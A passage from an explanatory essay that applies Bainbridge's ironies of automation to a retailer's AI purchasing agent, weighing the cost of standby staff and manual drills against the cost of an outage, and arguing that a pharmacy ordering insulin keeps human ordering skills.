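Keeping one buyer on standby would cost about $144,000 a year, assuming 2,000 hours at $72 an hour. Standby would also be a bad job. Bainbridge describes such work as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to maintain the skills it requires.

She suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If the retailer's three buyers worked without the agent for one day a month, their time would cost about $20,700 a year. If a two-week stop cost an unpractised team $20,000 per working day and a practised team $10,000, the drills would save $100,000 per stop. They would then pay for themselves if a stop happened at least once about every five years. The buyers could also permanently handle one type of product themselves, which would give the retailer a regular comparison with the agent.

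If the agent buys better than people do, every drill produces some worse orders. In medicine, a drill could mean a missed cancer. Buyers can avoid placing worse orders by writing down what they would order and then letting the agent's order go out as usual. Bainbridge thinks a very simple simulator can teach the basics, but it can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them to provide intelligence. Drills should therefore include surprises and teach general ways of solving problems.

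Drills are harder to justify on cost when the agent is more reliable. If it stopped only once in 20 years, the retailer would spend over $400,000 on practice to save $100,000. The retailer could reasonably let its staff lose the skill, provided it could survive two weeks with hardly any purchasing. But a pharmacy that uses an agent to order insulin should keep people who can do the ordering, however rarely the agent fails, because most of the harm would fall on its patients.
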